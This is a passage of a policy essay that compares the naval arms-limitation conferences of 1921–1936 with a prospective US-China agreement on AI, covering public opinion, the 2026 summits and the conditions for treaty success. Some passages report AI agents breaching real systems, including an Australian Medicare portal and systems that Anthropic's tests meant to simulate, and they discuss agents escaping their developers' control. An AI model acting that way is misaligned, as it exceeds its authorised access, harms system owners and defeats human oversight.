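| Lost jobs | Worker protection, retraining and income support | Slows new systems but leaves existing ones in use |
| Electricity bills | Higher charges for data centers, or local bans | Helps only if companies build less |
| Children's use of chatbots | Age limits and rules for product design | Very little |
| Loss of human control | Limits on dangerous development, at home and abroad | Addresses the worry directly |

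Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, citing CNBC, counted 41 local measures on data centers in ten states on 3 November 2026. The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, and a company could meet those complaints by building elsewhere. Local bans also restrict American computing but not China's, so they are no substitute for an agreement. But like the shortages of power and chips, they may make a ceiling easier for Washington to accept.

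Evidence of support for a limit on AI itself is stronger. In a 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. The question did not mention a treaty, inspections or what the United States should do if China refused. The institute's public call for a ban gathered more than 100,000 signatures within weeks, which is a large number for an AI campaign but far fewer than the 12 million people whom groups supporting disarmament claimed to represent in 1921.

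Other campaigns have narrower targets. A statement that the Center for AI Safety organized in November 2026 criticized one company, Anthropic, and drew over 1,000 signatures within a week. The Sanders and Casar bill would ban superintelligence in the United States, which asks much more of members of Congress than Borah did. A clause in the annual defense bill asking the president to open talks with China on mutual limits would be closer to Borah's method. Members who oppose a ban could vote for such a clause, and the president would have to respond.

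### What is known of Chinese opinion

The available surveys suggest that the Chinese public is much more enthusiastic about AI than the American public. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of respondents in China thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. However, Ipsos's online sample in China is more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, and people may hesitate to criticize a technology that their government promotes. The question was also about products, so someone who likes a translation app could still want a limit on superintelligence.

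Some prominent Chinese scientists have publicly supported limits on AI. Andrew Yao, who won computing's highest prize, the Turing Award, signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban. But no Chinese citizen could tour China collecting votes against a national programme, as Ozaki did in Japan. Chinese scientists may still influence officials in private, and Beijing may worry about unemployment or unrest caused by AI.

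During the Cold War, political scientists cited the Washington conference as a warning against counting on public opinion to restrain the Soviet side. The same caution applies to China. American voters could push their government into talks, and might later push it out if their mood changed. Chinese compliance would have to depend on what the leadership wants and what inspectors can see.

### Whether an agreement needs a catastrophe first

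The campaigners of 1921 had just lived through a war that killed about nine million soldiers. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and the worst harms it might cause, such as the loss of human control, are still forecasts. By Tarbell's reasoning, governments are unlikely to do much about them in time.

The record of 1921 only partly supports her. Wartime suffering made people receptive to disarmament, but its scale does not explain where the pressure was greatest. Britain lost about 750,000 servicemen and the United States about 116,000, yet the American disarmament campaign was much stronger. One reason is that the United States, unlike Britain, was not in the League, so American campaigners needed a different outlet. They also had a bill in Congress to rally behind.

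The campaigners relied on forecasts too. Libby's council promoted Will Irwin's *The Next War* (1921), which argued that another war, fought with aircraft and gas, would destroy civilization. Anne Rogers Minor led the Daughters of the American Revolution, the patriotic society that lent its hall to the conference. In *A Message From the President General* (Minor, 1921), she agreed that another war would probably destroy civilization and might end the human race. But she disagreed with the campaigners about arms limits, warning against "pacifist sentimentalism" and arguing that peace had to come before disarmament.

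A smaller event can sometimes make a forecast believable. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash, and one of its 23 crew members died that September. By 1955 more than 30 million Japanese had signed petitions against nuclear weapons. Fear of fallout helped build support for the 1963 test ban, although the ban took nine years and came only after the Cuban missile crisis.

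The AI incidents disclosed in 2026 share some of these features. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. One agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable." Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. The owners of these systems, like the fishermen, had not agreed to take part in the tests.

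So far the disclosures have not visibly changed the balance of American opinion. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported 63 percent in February, before most of the disclosures, and AP-NORC found 64 percent afterwards. YouGov (2026) found 71 percent in May, between those two polls. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so they could have missed a small shift. People who already thought AI was moving too fast may also have begun to care more about the issue, which none of these questions measured.

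The incidents have influenced people in the industry and officials more than the public. Amodei cited one of them when he called for a slower pace, and Australia began to consider new rules. A case with identifiable victims, such as a hospital that had to turn patients away, would probably reach far more voters than a data breach.

A disaster could also speed up the race, because fear can persuade a government either to seek limits or to make sure it is stronger next time. The First World War led to larger building programmes in the United States and Japan before it led to limits. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to the test ban and to a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow, but the Soviet Union also went on to build many more missiles.

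The political effect of a serious AI incident would depend largely on whom people blamed. If an American company lost control of its own system, the American and Chinese governments could both see the same danger in their own laboratories. If Americans believed that China had attacked them, Congress would be more likely to fund a faster AI programme than to support talks. People could easily mistake the first case for the second, because an AI agent that escapes its developer's control can look much like a foreign hacker. Washington and Beijing could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance to notify each other of serious incidents and to share enough evidence to establish the cause.

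## Political settlement between the rivals

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The naval powers settled much more in 1921 and 1922. Besides limiting their ships, they ended an alliance, made rules for their conduct in China and stopped fortifying most of the islands between them.

### The bargain around the ship limits

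Britain and Japan had been allies since 1902, at first against Russia. By 1921 neither Russia nor Germany threatened them in the Pacific, and many Americans suspected that the alliance's only remaining use was against the United States. Under the Five-Power Treaty's ceilings, the British and Japanese fleets would together have 840,000 tons of capital ships, compared with 525,000 for the American fleet. Equality with Britain was therefore worth little to the United States as long as Britain might side with Japan.

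The Four-Power Treaty of 13 December 1921 replaced the alliance. The United States, Britain, Japan and France promised to respect one another's island possessions in the Pacific and to confer if a dispute arose. None of them had to fight for another. Two days later Hughes announced that the three main naval powers had agreed on a tonnage ratio.

The powers signed the Nine-Power Treaty on the same day as the naval treaty. The five naval powers, Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal promised to respect the independence and territory of China, the ninth signatory, and to leave every country an equal chance to trade there. In a separate agreement, Japan returned the former German territory in Shandong that it had seized in 1914. The Nine-Power Treaty had no penalties for violations, and it did not stop Japan from occupying Manchuria in 1931.

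The political terms were harder to get through the Senate than the ship limits. Senators approved the naval treaty by 74 votes to 1, but the Four-Power Treaty by only 67 to 27, four votes more than it needed. Opponents suspected the treaty was a disguised alliance, so the Senate added a statement that the United States had made no commitment to use force.

### Why Japan could accept three tons for every five

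Japanese naval planners wanted a fleet at least 70 percent as strong as America's, while American planners insisted on 60 percent for Japan. The Japanese figure came from a belief that an attacking fleet needed to be about 50 percent larger than the defender's. At 70 percent, the American fleet would be 43 percent larger than Japan's, and at 60 percent, it would be 67 percent larger.

Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, accepted 60 percent in exchange for limits on American and British bases in the western Pacific, according to The National Interest. Hughes had an advantage because American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's cables, which showed that Katō could go down to 60 percent if he got a freeze on fortifications.

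Article XIX of the naval treaty contained the freeze. The United States could not build new bases or strengthen old ones in the Philippines, Guam or the Aleutian Islands, but it could in Hawaii. Britain accepted the same rule for Hong Kong and its Pacific islands east of 110 degrees longitude. Singapore, where Britain planned a large base, lay just west of that line, so the rule did not cover it. Japan accepted the rule for Formosa (now Taiwan) and several of its smaller island groups, but not for its main islands.

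American planners estimated that a fleet lost about a tenth of its fighting strength for every thousand miles it steamed from its base, because hulls fouled, engines wore out and crews tired. The table applies this rule to a full fleet of 525,000 tons attacking Japan's 315,000. Without any loss from distance, the attacker would be 1.67 times as strong.

| Starting base | Position under Article XIX | Nautical miles to Yokohama (approximate) | Attacker's strength relative to Japan's |
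|---|---|---|---|
| Guam | Frozen | 1,350 | 1.44 |
| Hong Kong | Frozen | 1,600 | 1.40 |
| Manila | Frozen | 1,750 | 1.38 |
| Singapore | Free | 2,900 | 1.18 |
| Pearl Harbor, Hawaii | Free | 3,400 | 1.10 |

The rule is crude and leaves out repairs. The United States had no dry dock west of Hawaii that could take a modern battleship, so a damaged ship would have had to sail more than 3,000 miles for repairs. Britain and the United States also had to keep some ships in other oceans. Japan could therefore expect to fight on roughly equal terms near its own coast, despite the ratio.

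The same distances protected Hawaii and the American west coast from Japan, and Britain kept the option of a base at Singapore. But neither Western power could easily defend the Philippines or Hong Kong. John Maurer, a professor at the U.S. Naval War College, concludes in The National Interest that the exchange gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific.

### What could protect the weaker side in AI

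Geography helped make a smaller navy safe for Japan in its home waters, but it wouldn't help a country with a seventh of its rival's compute, because a hacking tool works as well from the other side of the world as from next door. That country would need something else to make its inferior position safe.

For China, the closest substitute is its nuclear arsenal. Even if China were far behind in AI, it could destroy American cities, which limits what Washington could demand of it. That protection would fail if AI let the United States locate China's missiles and submarines or disable the systems that command them. The two governments could promise not to use AI in this way, but that would be much weaker than Article XIX because a government could break a promise about software in an afternoon without anyone noticing. A naval base takes years to build, and other countries can see the work.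 Britain did not open Singapore's large dry dock until 1938.

American companies could also give China time to repair its software. If they sent fixes to Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies before releasing a model as good at hacking as Mythos, China would have less to fear from an American lead. China could test whether the fixes worked. American intelligence agencies would lose some of the flaws they use for spying, so the United States would be giving up some of its ability to attack, as it did with the empty docks at Guam.

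### Whether an AI lead would last

These measures matter less if the leading country expects to win outright. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one side dominate the world. The case for expecting one in AI rests on AI's ability to speed up its own development. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and reaches a model that makes its research ten times as fast. By the time the follower builds a similar model, the leader has made progress that would have taken five years at the old speed.

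If that is right, a leader that agreed to stay level would give up an enormous prize, and a follower would be desperate because it might never get another chance to catch up. No one expected so much from battleships. A country that won the building race would have had the strongest fleet for some years, but its ships would have aged and its rivals would have kept their shipyards. Britain had made most of its own battleships obsolete in 1906 by completing the *Dreadnought*, a faster ship with many more heavy guns.

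The opposing case is that a lead in AI is hard to keep and may be dangerous to use. Chinese developers are only months behind, and theft could close the gap at once. Faster research may also run short of chips for experiments. And the leader may be unable to control what it builds, as this year's incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest.

How these two cases affect a government's choice depends on

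- *p*, the chance that the leader beats its rival, if either of them keeps control,
- *q*, the chance that the race ends with neither side in control,
- *W*, the value of winning,
- *L*, the cost of losing to the rival, and
- *D*, the cost of losing control.

If an agreement that preserves the present balance counts as zero, the leader should prefer it when

*q* × *D* > (1 − *q*) × (*p* × *W* − (1 − *p*) × *L*)

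If *W* and *L* are both 100 and *q* is 10 percent, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning should sign only if the harm from losing control would exceed 540. At 60 percent, the threshold falls to 180, and at 50 percent, any harm at all is enough. A government's confidence in its lead can thus matter as much as its fear of AI, and governments may act on that confidence even if it is mistaken.

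American officials mostly speak as if the lead is worth protecting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American developers had to stay ahead because that was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also thought China was probably many years behind in chips. But if Chinese models are already dangerous while China is behind, a lead alone does not provide safety. Bessent's remark supports cooperation on security at least as well as it supports racing.

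### The talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November. In Beijing in May, they agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They signed nothing on guardrails, as Stan (2026) points out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

The first round took place in September, during trade negotiations in New York. Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Officials from the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024.

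Xi then visited Washington, where the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and create the incident channel. In the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026), the White House promised another exchange "by November 2026," and Beijing promised one "in November 2026." The statements also used different names for the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese statement still called it AI.

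On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use the dialogue to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and ways of keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance these talks.

Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails," but that "we didn't get into the definition," according to BigGo Finance. He also said that day that he would not allow strong regulations meant to suppress AI. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails, but it records Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and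 keep AI under human control.

Bessent gave the most specific account the next day, telling CNBC that both sides had agreed not to launch any major military operation without a human involved. This would extend the understanding Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that the Chinese account of Shenzhen does not confirm the agreement and that neither government has explained how it would work. "Minimum guardrails" therefore has no agreed public meaning beyond a general commitment to human control.

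By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate November round of the dialogue. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange, though neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's described it that way.

### Crisis communication or a start toward limits

So far the talks have mainly produced a channel for crisis communication, and even that is unfinished. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

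A working channel would still be useful, because a quick warning could keep either government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack. But both countries could exchange such warnings and still develop AI as fast as they liked. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they agreed to any limit on long-range missiles.

The promise of human involvement does not restrict development either. A commander could satisfy it by approving a list of targets that an AI system had chosen in seconds. Bessent's wording also leaves open whether a large cyberattack counts as a major military operation.

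Joint work on testing has more potential, because an agreement on dangerous models needs tests that both sides accept. Negotiators would make clearer progress toward limits if they compared compute figures, discussed a training threshold or let foreign experts visit a data center. The announcements include none of these steps.

Maurer argues that China today resembles the Japan of the 1930s more than the Japan of 1921, because it has refused to negotiate over nuclear weapons while expanding its arsenal. The positions are partly reversed on AI, where Xi urged safeguards in September while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). A country that is behind has an interest in slowing the leader, so Xi's appeal is weak evidence that he would accept inspections, but it does give Washington a reason to ask whether he would.

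### Whether Taiwan and chips belong in the bargain

An agreement on AI limits could hardly leave out export controls. A ceiling on training would limit how much computing power China may use, and the United States already tries to limit how much it can get. If Washington kept tightening its controls, Beijing would have little reason to think that a ceiling protected its position. After the May summit, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, judged in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) that Beijing wanted to forestall new controls. Washington nevertheless announced some three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

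The United States could promise not to tighten its controls further, rather than lift them all, as long as China stayed under the ceiling and admitted inspectors. Article XIX similarly left existing fortifications in place and forbade new ones.

Taiwan is harder to deal with because it makes most of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island as its own. A Chinese blockade or invasion would upset any balance of compute and probably end inspections in both countries. The two governments also give Taiwan different weight in public. The White House left it out of its fact sheet on the May summit (The Federal, *White House fact sheet on Trump’s China visit highlights trade deals*). Xinhua's account of Shenzhen includes both Xi's warning about Taiwan and Trump's statement that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence."

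An AI agreement tied to a full settlement of Taiwan's status would probably fail. Twenty-seven senators voted against Harding's consultation pact over Pacific islands, and a deal that seemed to trade away Taiwan would meet far more opposition. The settlement would also decide the future of 23 million people who were not represented at the talks.

A standstill over Taiwan is a more realistic aim. China would refrain from force or blockade, and the United States would keep its present policy of not supporting independence. When the naval powers limited their fleets, they agreed to leave the Philippines and Formosa as they were, without settling who should own them. That was enough for a treaty that any member could later leave. Either side could also abandon a standstill over Taiwan, so an AI agreement would need to leave both sides safe if it broke down.

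## Why some naval conferences succeeded and others failed

The naval powers held four main conferences between 1921 and 1936, and only two of them capped the size of fleets. Warships were about as easy to observe, and had as little commercial use, when the conferences failed as when they succeeded. Comparing the four outcomes can therefore help separate conditions that a treaty may need, such as these, from the events that decide whether governments sign one.

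### Capital ships and auxiliary ships in 1922

In 1922 the same five governments limited their capital ships but not the number of their auxiliary ships. War-weariness, tight budgets and the political settlement in the Pacific applied equally to both kinds of ship, so they cannot explain the difference.

France's refusal to accept a low ratio for submarines better explains the failure to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines before 1930 than the ships themselves do. The Japanese admiral Kobayashi Seizo, whose views Fanning records, believed that Britain had rejected limits on cruisers because France had so many submarines. More yards could build a destroyer or a submarine than a battleship, and build it faster, but three of the same powers still capped all three types in 1930, when the ships were no easier to monitor.

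The United States also had less to offer, because it had few modern cruisers to sacrifice.

The 1922 treaty helped create the cruiser rivalry that the next conference tried to end. Navies began building cruisers right up to the treaty's limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and in 1927 Time magazine blamed this limit for a new type of "super-cruiser." By then Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers built or under construction and the United States had 155,000, according to the military historian Jon Hoffman.

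### The cruiser dispute at Geneva, 1927

The United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva on 20 June 1927. The main quarrel was between Britain and the United States, although neither expected to fight the other.

Britain wanted a large number of cruisers. Admiral Jellicoe, who had commanded its main fleet in the First World War, told the conference that Britain needed 70. He calculated that a fleet needed five cruisers for every three capital ships, or 25 for Britain's planned 15, and that another 45 were needed to protect trade. About 12 of those 45 would be refueling or under repair at any moment, leaving one for every 2,500 miles of an 80,000-mile network of sea routes. Of the 70 cruisers, 15 would be large, and the other 55 could be cheaper ships of 7,500 tons with 6-inch guns.

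The United States wanted equality with Britain and the freedom to build large ships. It had few overseas bases, so its cruisers had to travel far without refueling. Its admirals also thought that a ship with 6-inch guns would lose to one with 8-inch guns, which fired shells more than twice as heavy. A 6-inch limit would have given Britain a further advantage, because dozens of its merchant ships could carry guns of that size in wartime.

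The American delegates proposed a ceiling of 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers each for Britain and the United States. Britain wanted 70 cruisers, which would have come to about 562,500 tons. Under a ceiling of 300,000 tons, it could have had the 15 large cruisers it wanted but only 20 small ones, for a total of 35. But if the ceiling had been raised to 562,500 tons, the United States could have built 56 large cruisers, giving it a much stronger fleet in battle than Britain's.

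Britain insisted that its needs did not depend on what others built. According to Time's *International Cruiser Crux*, the chief American delegate, Hugh Gibson, tested this by suggesting that Britain have most of the small cruisers it wanted while the United States kept a slight lead in large ones. If Britain's claim were true, the American lead should not have mattered. The claim was open to doubt because in May Admiral Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, had told the Cabinet that the figure of 70 cruisers rested on the estimated strength of the other powers.

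On 5 July the Americans said they would not discuss any cruiser total above 400,000 tons. Britain and Japan then worked out a compromise that covered cruisers and destroyers together and allowed each country a few large cruisers. The British Cabinet called its delegates home, and Churchill and Beatty argued against concessions. In the American delegation, Rear Admiral Frank Schofield redrafted the telegram to Washington about the compromise, leaving out the arguments for concessions. The United States rejected the plan, and the conference closed on 4 August without a treaty.

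Fanning blames the failure of the 1927 Geneva conference mainly on national leaders' lack of determination. Each delegation presented what its admirals had recommended. President Coolidge spent the conference in South Dakota and told his secretary of state to state the American position clearly and "let blame fall where may." The three governments had also avoided serious talks beforehand, partly because they remembered how well Hughes's surprise had worked in 1921. But Hughes had surprised the other powers by offering to scrap American ships. In 1927 Britain led in cruisers and would not cut its fleet, and the United States had only recently begun building its first large ones.

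### What changed by 1930

Herbert Hoover became U.S. president in March 1929, and Ramsay MacDonald, the Labour leader, became Britain's prime minister in June. Both wanted an agreement and were willing to overrule their admirals. The Admiralty reluctantly lowered its demand from 70 cruisers to 60, and MacDonald then offered 50. Hoover settled for 18 large cruisers, although the U.S. Navy's General Board, a panel of senior officers, wanted 21.

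Governments also changed how they negotiated. *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference* explains that they had concluded from Geneva that technical specialists could not reach an agreement and should only advise. The British and American governments settled most of their differences before the London conference. MacDonald took no military advisers when he visited Hoover in October 1929.

Two other changes made a bargain easier. Congress had authorized a large cruiser programme in 1929, so the United States now had ships to trade away. American designers had also developed a faster-firing 6-inch gun, which Hoover's chief naval adviser, Admiral William Pratt, considered an acceptable substitute for the 8-inch gun on many cruisers. Most of the General Board disagreed, but they were comparing the 8-inch gun with an older 6-inch model.

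The Depression explains less about the naval agreement than its timing suggests. Britain issued the invitations on 7 October 1929, more than two weeks before the Wall Street crash, when the British and American positions on cruisers were already close. Japan did have a financial reason to cooperate before the crash. Prime Minister Hamaguchi's government wanted to return to the gold standard, which fixed a currency's value in gold. It needed Western loans to do so safely, and cooperating on naval limits was a good way to get them.

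Japan still wanted 70 percent of American strength. Senator David Reed and Ambassador Matsudaira Tsuneo found a way to give it nearly that much without openly conceding the ratio. Japan formally received 60 percent of the American tonnage in large cruisers, but the United States agreed to delay its last three ships. Without them, Japan had about 72 percent of the American tonnage. Japan also received 70 percent in small cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines.

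The final totals were surprisingly close to the compromise that the United States had rejected at Geneva.

| | Compromise of July 1927 | London treaty of 1930 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, cruisers and destroyers | 500,000 tons | 489,000 tons |
| United States, cruisers and destroyers | 500,000 tons | 473,500 tons |
| Japan, cruisers and destroyers | 325,000 tons | 314,350 tons |
| Britain, large cruisers | 12, plus 4 earlier ships | 15 |
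| United States, large cruisers | 12 | 18 |
| Japan, large cruisers | 8, plus 4 earlier ships | 12 |

The 1927 plan also let each navy keep some ships past their age limit, so the totals are not exactly comparable. Even so, the main differences were that the United States got six more large cruisers and the British government would accept a total of 50 cruisers. Willing governments could close the gap that ended the Geneva conference.

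The same governments could not bring France and Italy into these limits. Italy demanded equality with France, and France refused. France would have accepted tighter limits in return for a promise of military help, but neither Britain nor the United States would give one.

### What changed by 1936

Japan's navy had objected to the ratio long before the government abandoned it. In March 1929 the navy's leaders approved a report that named the United States and Britain as Japan's main enemies and suggested abandoning the treaty limits. Prime Minister Hamaguchi overruled the navy in 1930. The next year, Japanese army officers seized Manchuria without their government's approval. After the League of Nations condemned the conquest in 1933, Japan announced that it would leave.

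Hall's *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (1982) describes how little room for compromise remained. In 1934 Captain Shimomura Shosuke told the American naval attaché in Tokyo that delegates who accepted the existing ratio could not go home to live, and that no government that agreed to it could survive. Shimomura had a motive to exaggerate, since he was preparing the Americans for Japan's demands. But political murders, including Hamaguchi's, had made his warning believable. That December, Japan gave notice that it would end the Five-Power Treaty.

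Germany made Britain harder to satisfy in naval negotiations. The part of Germany's 1934 naval budget that covered spending outside normal running costs rose by 90 percent. British ministers had to plan for dangers in Europe and East Asia at once, and in June 1934 they again asked for 70 cruisers. The American negotiator, Norman Davis, had brought President Roosevelt's proposal to cut navies by a fifth. His delegation was "greatly surprised and shocked," and the talks stalled before any Japanese delegates arrived.

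Hall thinks the American refusal to bargain made sense. Any increase for Britain would have invited Japan to ask for one too. The United States was confident that it could outbuild Japan if the treaties collapsed, and it wanted Japan to be blamed for the collapse. Japan had more reason to resent the limits because they restricted its building more than America's. Hoffman points out that Congress had paid for fewer ships than the treaties allowed.

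The last conference opened in London on 9 December 1935. Japan asked for a common upper limit, which would have let it build a fleet as large as the American or British one. The other powers refused, and Japan walked out in January. On 25 March 1936, the United States, Britain and France signed a treaty that limited the size of new ships but not total tonnage, and stopped the building of large cruisers.

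### The four conferences compared

The table sets the four conferences against the nine conditions. It adds one more, whether leaders were ready to overrule their admirals.

| Condition | Washington, 1921–22 | Geneva, 1927 | London, 1930 | London, 1935–36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few capable states | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but Germany was building again |
| Large, visible ships | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with less access to Japanese yards |
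| Few makers of armor and heavy guns | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No civilian market | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strained budgets | Britain and Japan | Britain and Japan | All three, increasingly | Yes, but rearmament came first |
| Government-owned fleets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shipbuilders unable to block a treaty | Yes | Probably, despite Shearer | Yes | Yes |
| Strong public pressure for limits | Yes, above all in the United States | Weak | Moderate | Strong in Britain, stifled in Japan |
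| Political quarrels settled | Yes, in the Pacific | Partly | Yes between Britain and the United States, no between France and Italy | No |
| Leaders ready to overrule admirals | Yes | No | Yes | Not in Japan |
| **Result** | **Capital ships and carriers capped** | **No treaty** | **Three powers cap auxiliary ships** | **Limits on ship size only, without Japan** |

At every conference, warships had visible hulls, few builders, government owners and no civilian market. These conditions therefore cannot be the immediate reason some conferences ended in agreement and others did not.

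These conditions may still have been necessary for agreement, since a conference can meet every necessary condition and still fail. To test whether visible ships were necessary, a historian would need a conference about ships that were hard to see, and there was none. The failure to limit aircraft suggests that visibility may have been necessary, but aircraft differed from warships in too many other ways to settle the question.

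Strained budgets also poorly explain the difference between Geneva and London, since Japan went to Geneva only months after a banking crisis. Public pressure was not enough either. More than ten million people supported reducing armaments by international agreement in the Peace Ballot, an unofficial British vote in 1934 and 1935, but they had no influence over the Japanese navy.

Leaders' willingness to overrule their admirals best fits the pattern of success and failure. In 1921 American naval experts wanted 820,000 tons of capital ships, but Hughes settled for 525,000. Katō Tomosaburō, though an admiral himself, also accepted less than his navy's planners wanted. MacDonald, Hoover and Hamaguchi made similar choices in 1929 and 1930. At the failed 1927 conference, Coolidge and the British Cabinet had largely followed their admirals.

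Four cases are too few to prove that this was the cause. Suppose each condition were simply present or absent at each conference, as if by the toss of a coin. The chance that one condition would match the pattern of success, failure, success and failure is 1 in 16. Among nine unrelated conditions, the chance that at least one would match is

1 − (15/16)⁹ ≈ 44%

A perfect match is therefore weak evidence by itself. Several conditions also changed together. Relations between Britain and the United States improved under the same leaders who overruled the admirals, so we cannot tell from the record how much each change contributed. The conferences also influenced one another. After the failure at Geneva, which helped to persuade Congress to authorize more cruisers, governments learned to put civilians in charge. Both changes helped produce the 1930 agreement.

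Comparing Geneva and London is more informative than a sample of two would usually be. The same three powers discussed the same kinds of ships and ended with similar totals, which leaves fewer other differences that could explain why one conference failed and the other succeeded. Letters, telegrams and Cabinet papers also show who made each concession and when.

### What the three views can claim

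Every naval agreement covered ships that were visible and had no civilian use, which supports the mismatch view. But this does not show that an AI agreement would fail without these features, because no naval conference tested that. The evidence for Gray's version of the view is mixed. The breakdown with Japan in 1936 fits his claim that adversaries cannot agree on limits that matter, but Geneva does not fit his claim that friendly states agree easily, since Britain and the United States failed to agree there even though they were unlikely to fight each other.

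The best evidence for the hardware view is how quickly negotiators made progress once their leaders wanted a deal. They could trade tons, gun sizes and building dates, as Reed and Matsudaira did, and a limit on compute would give AI negotiators similar units. But delegates at Geneva had the same units and argued for seven weeks without reaching agreement. Better ways of counting chips would give the United States and China something to bargain over, but wouldn't make either country willing to give anything up.

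The political view best explains the changes in outcome, and the evidence for it predates the results. MacDonald had offered to reduce Britain's cruisers months before the London conference opened, and Japan had given notice a year before its delegates walked out of the last conference. This evidence does not establish that political will is enough, because every government that limited its fleet could also count its rivals' ships. It does not show what equally willing governments would have done about a weapon they could not count.
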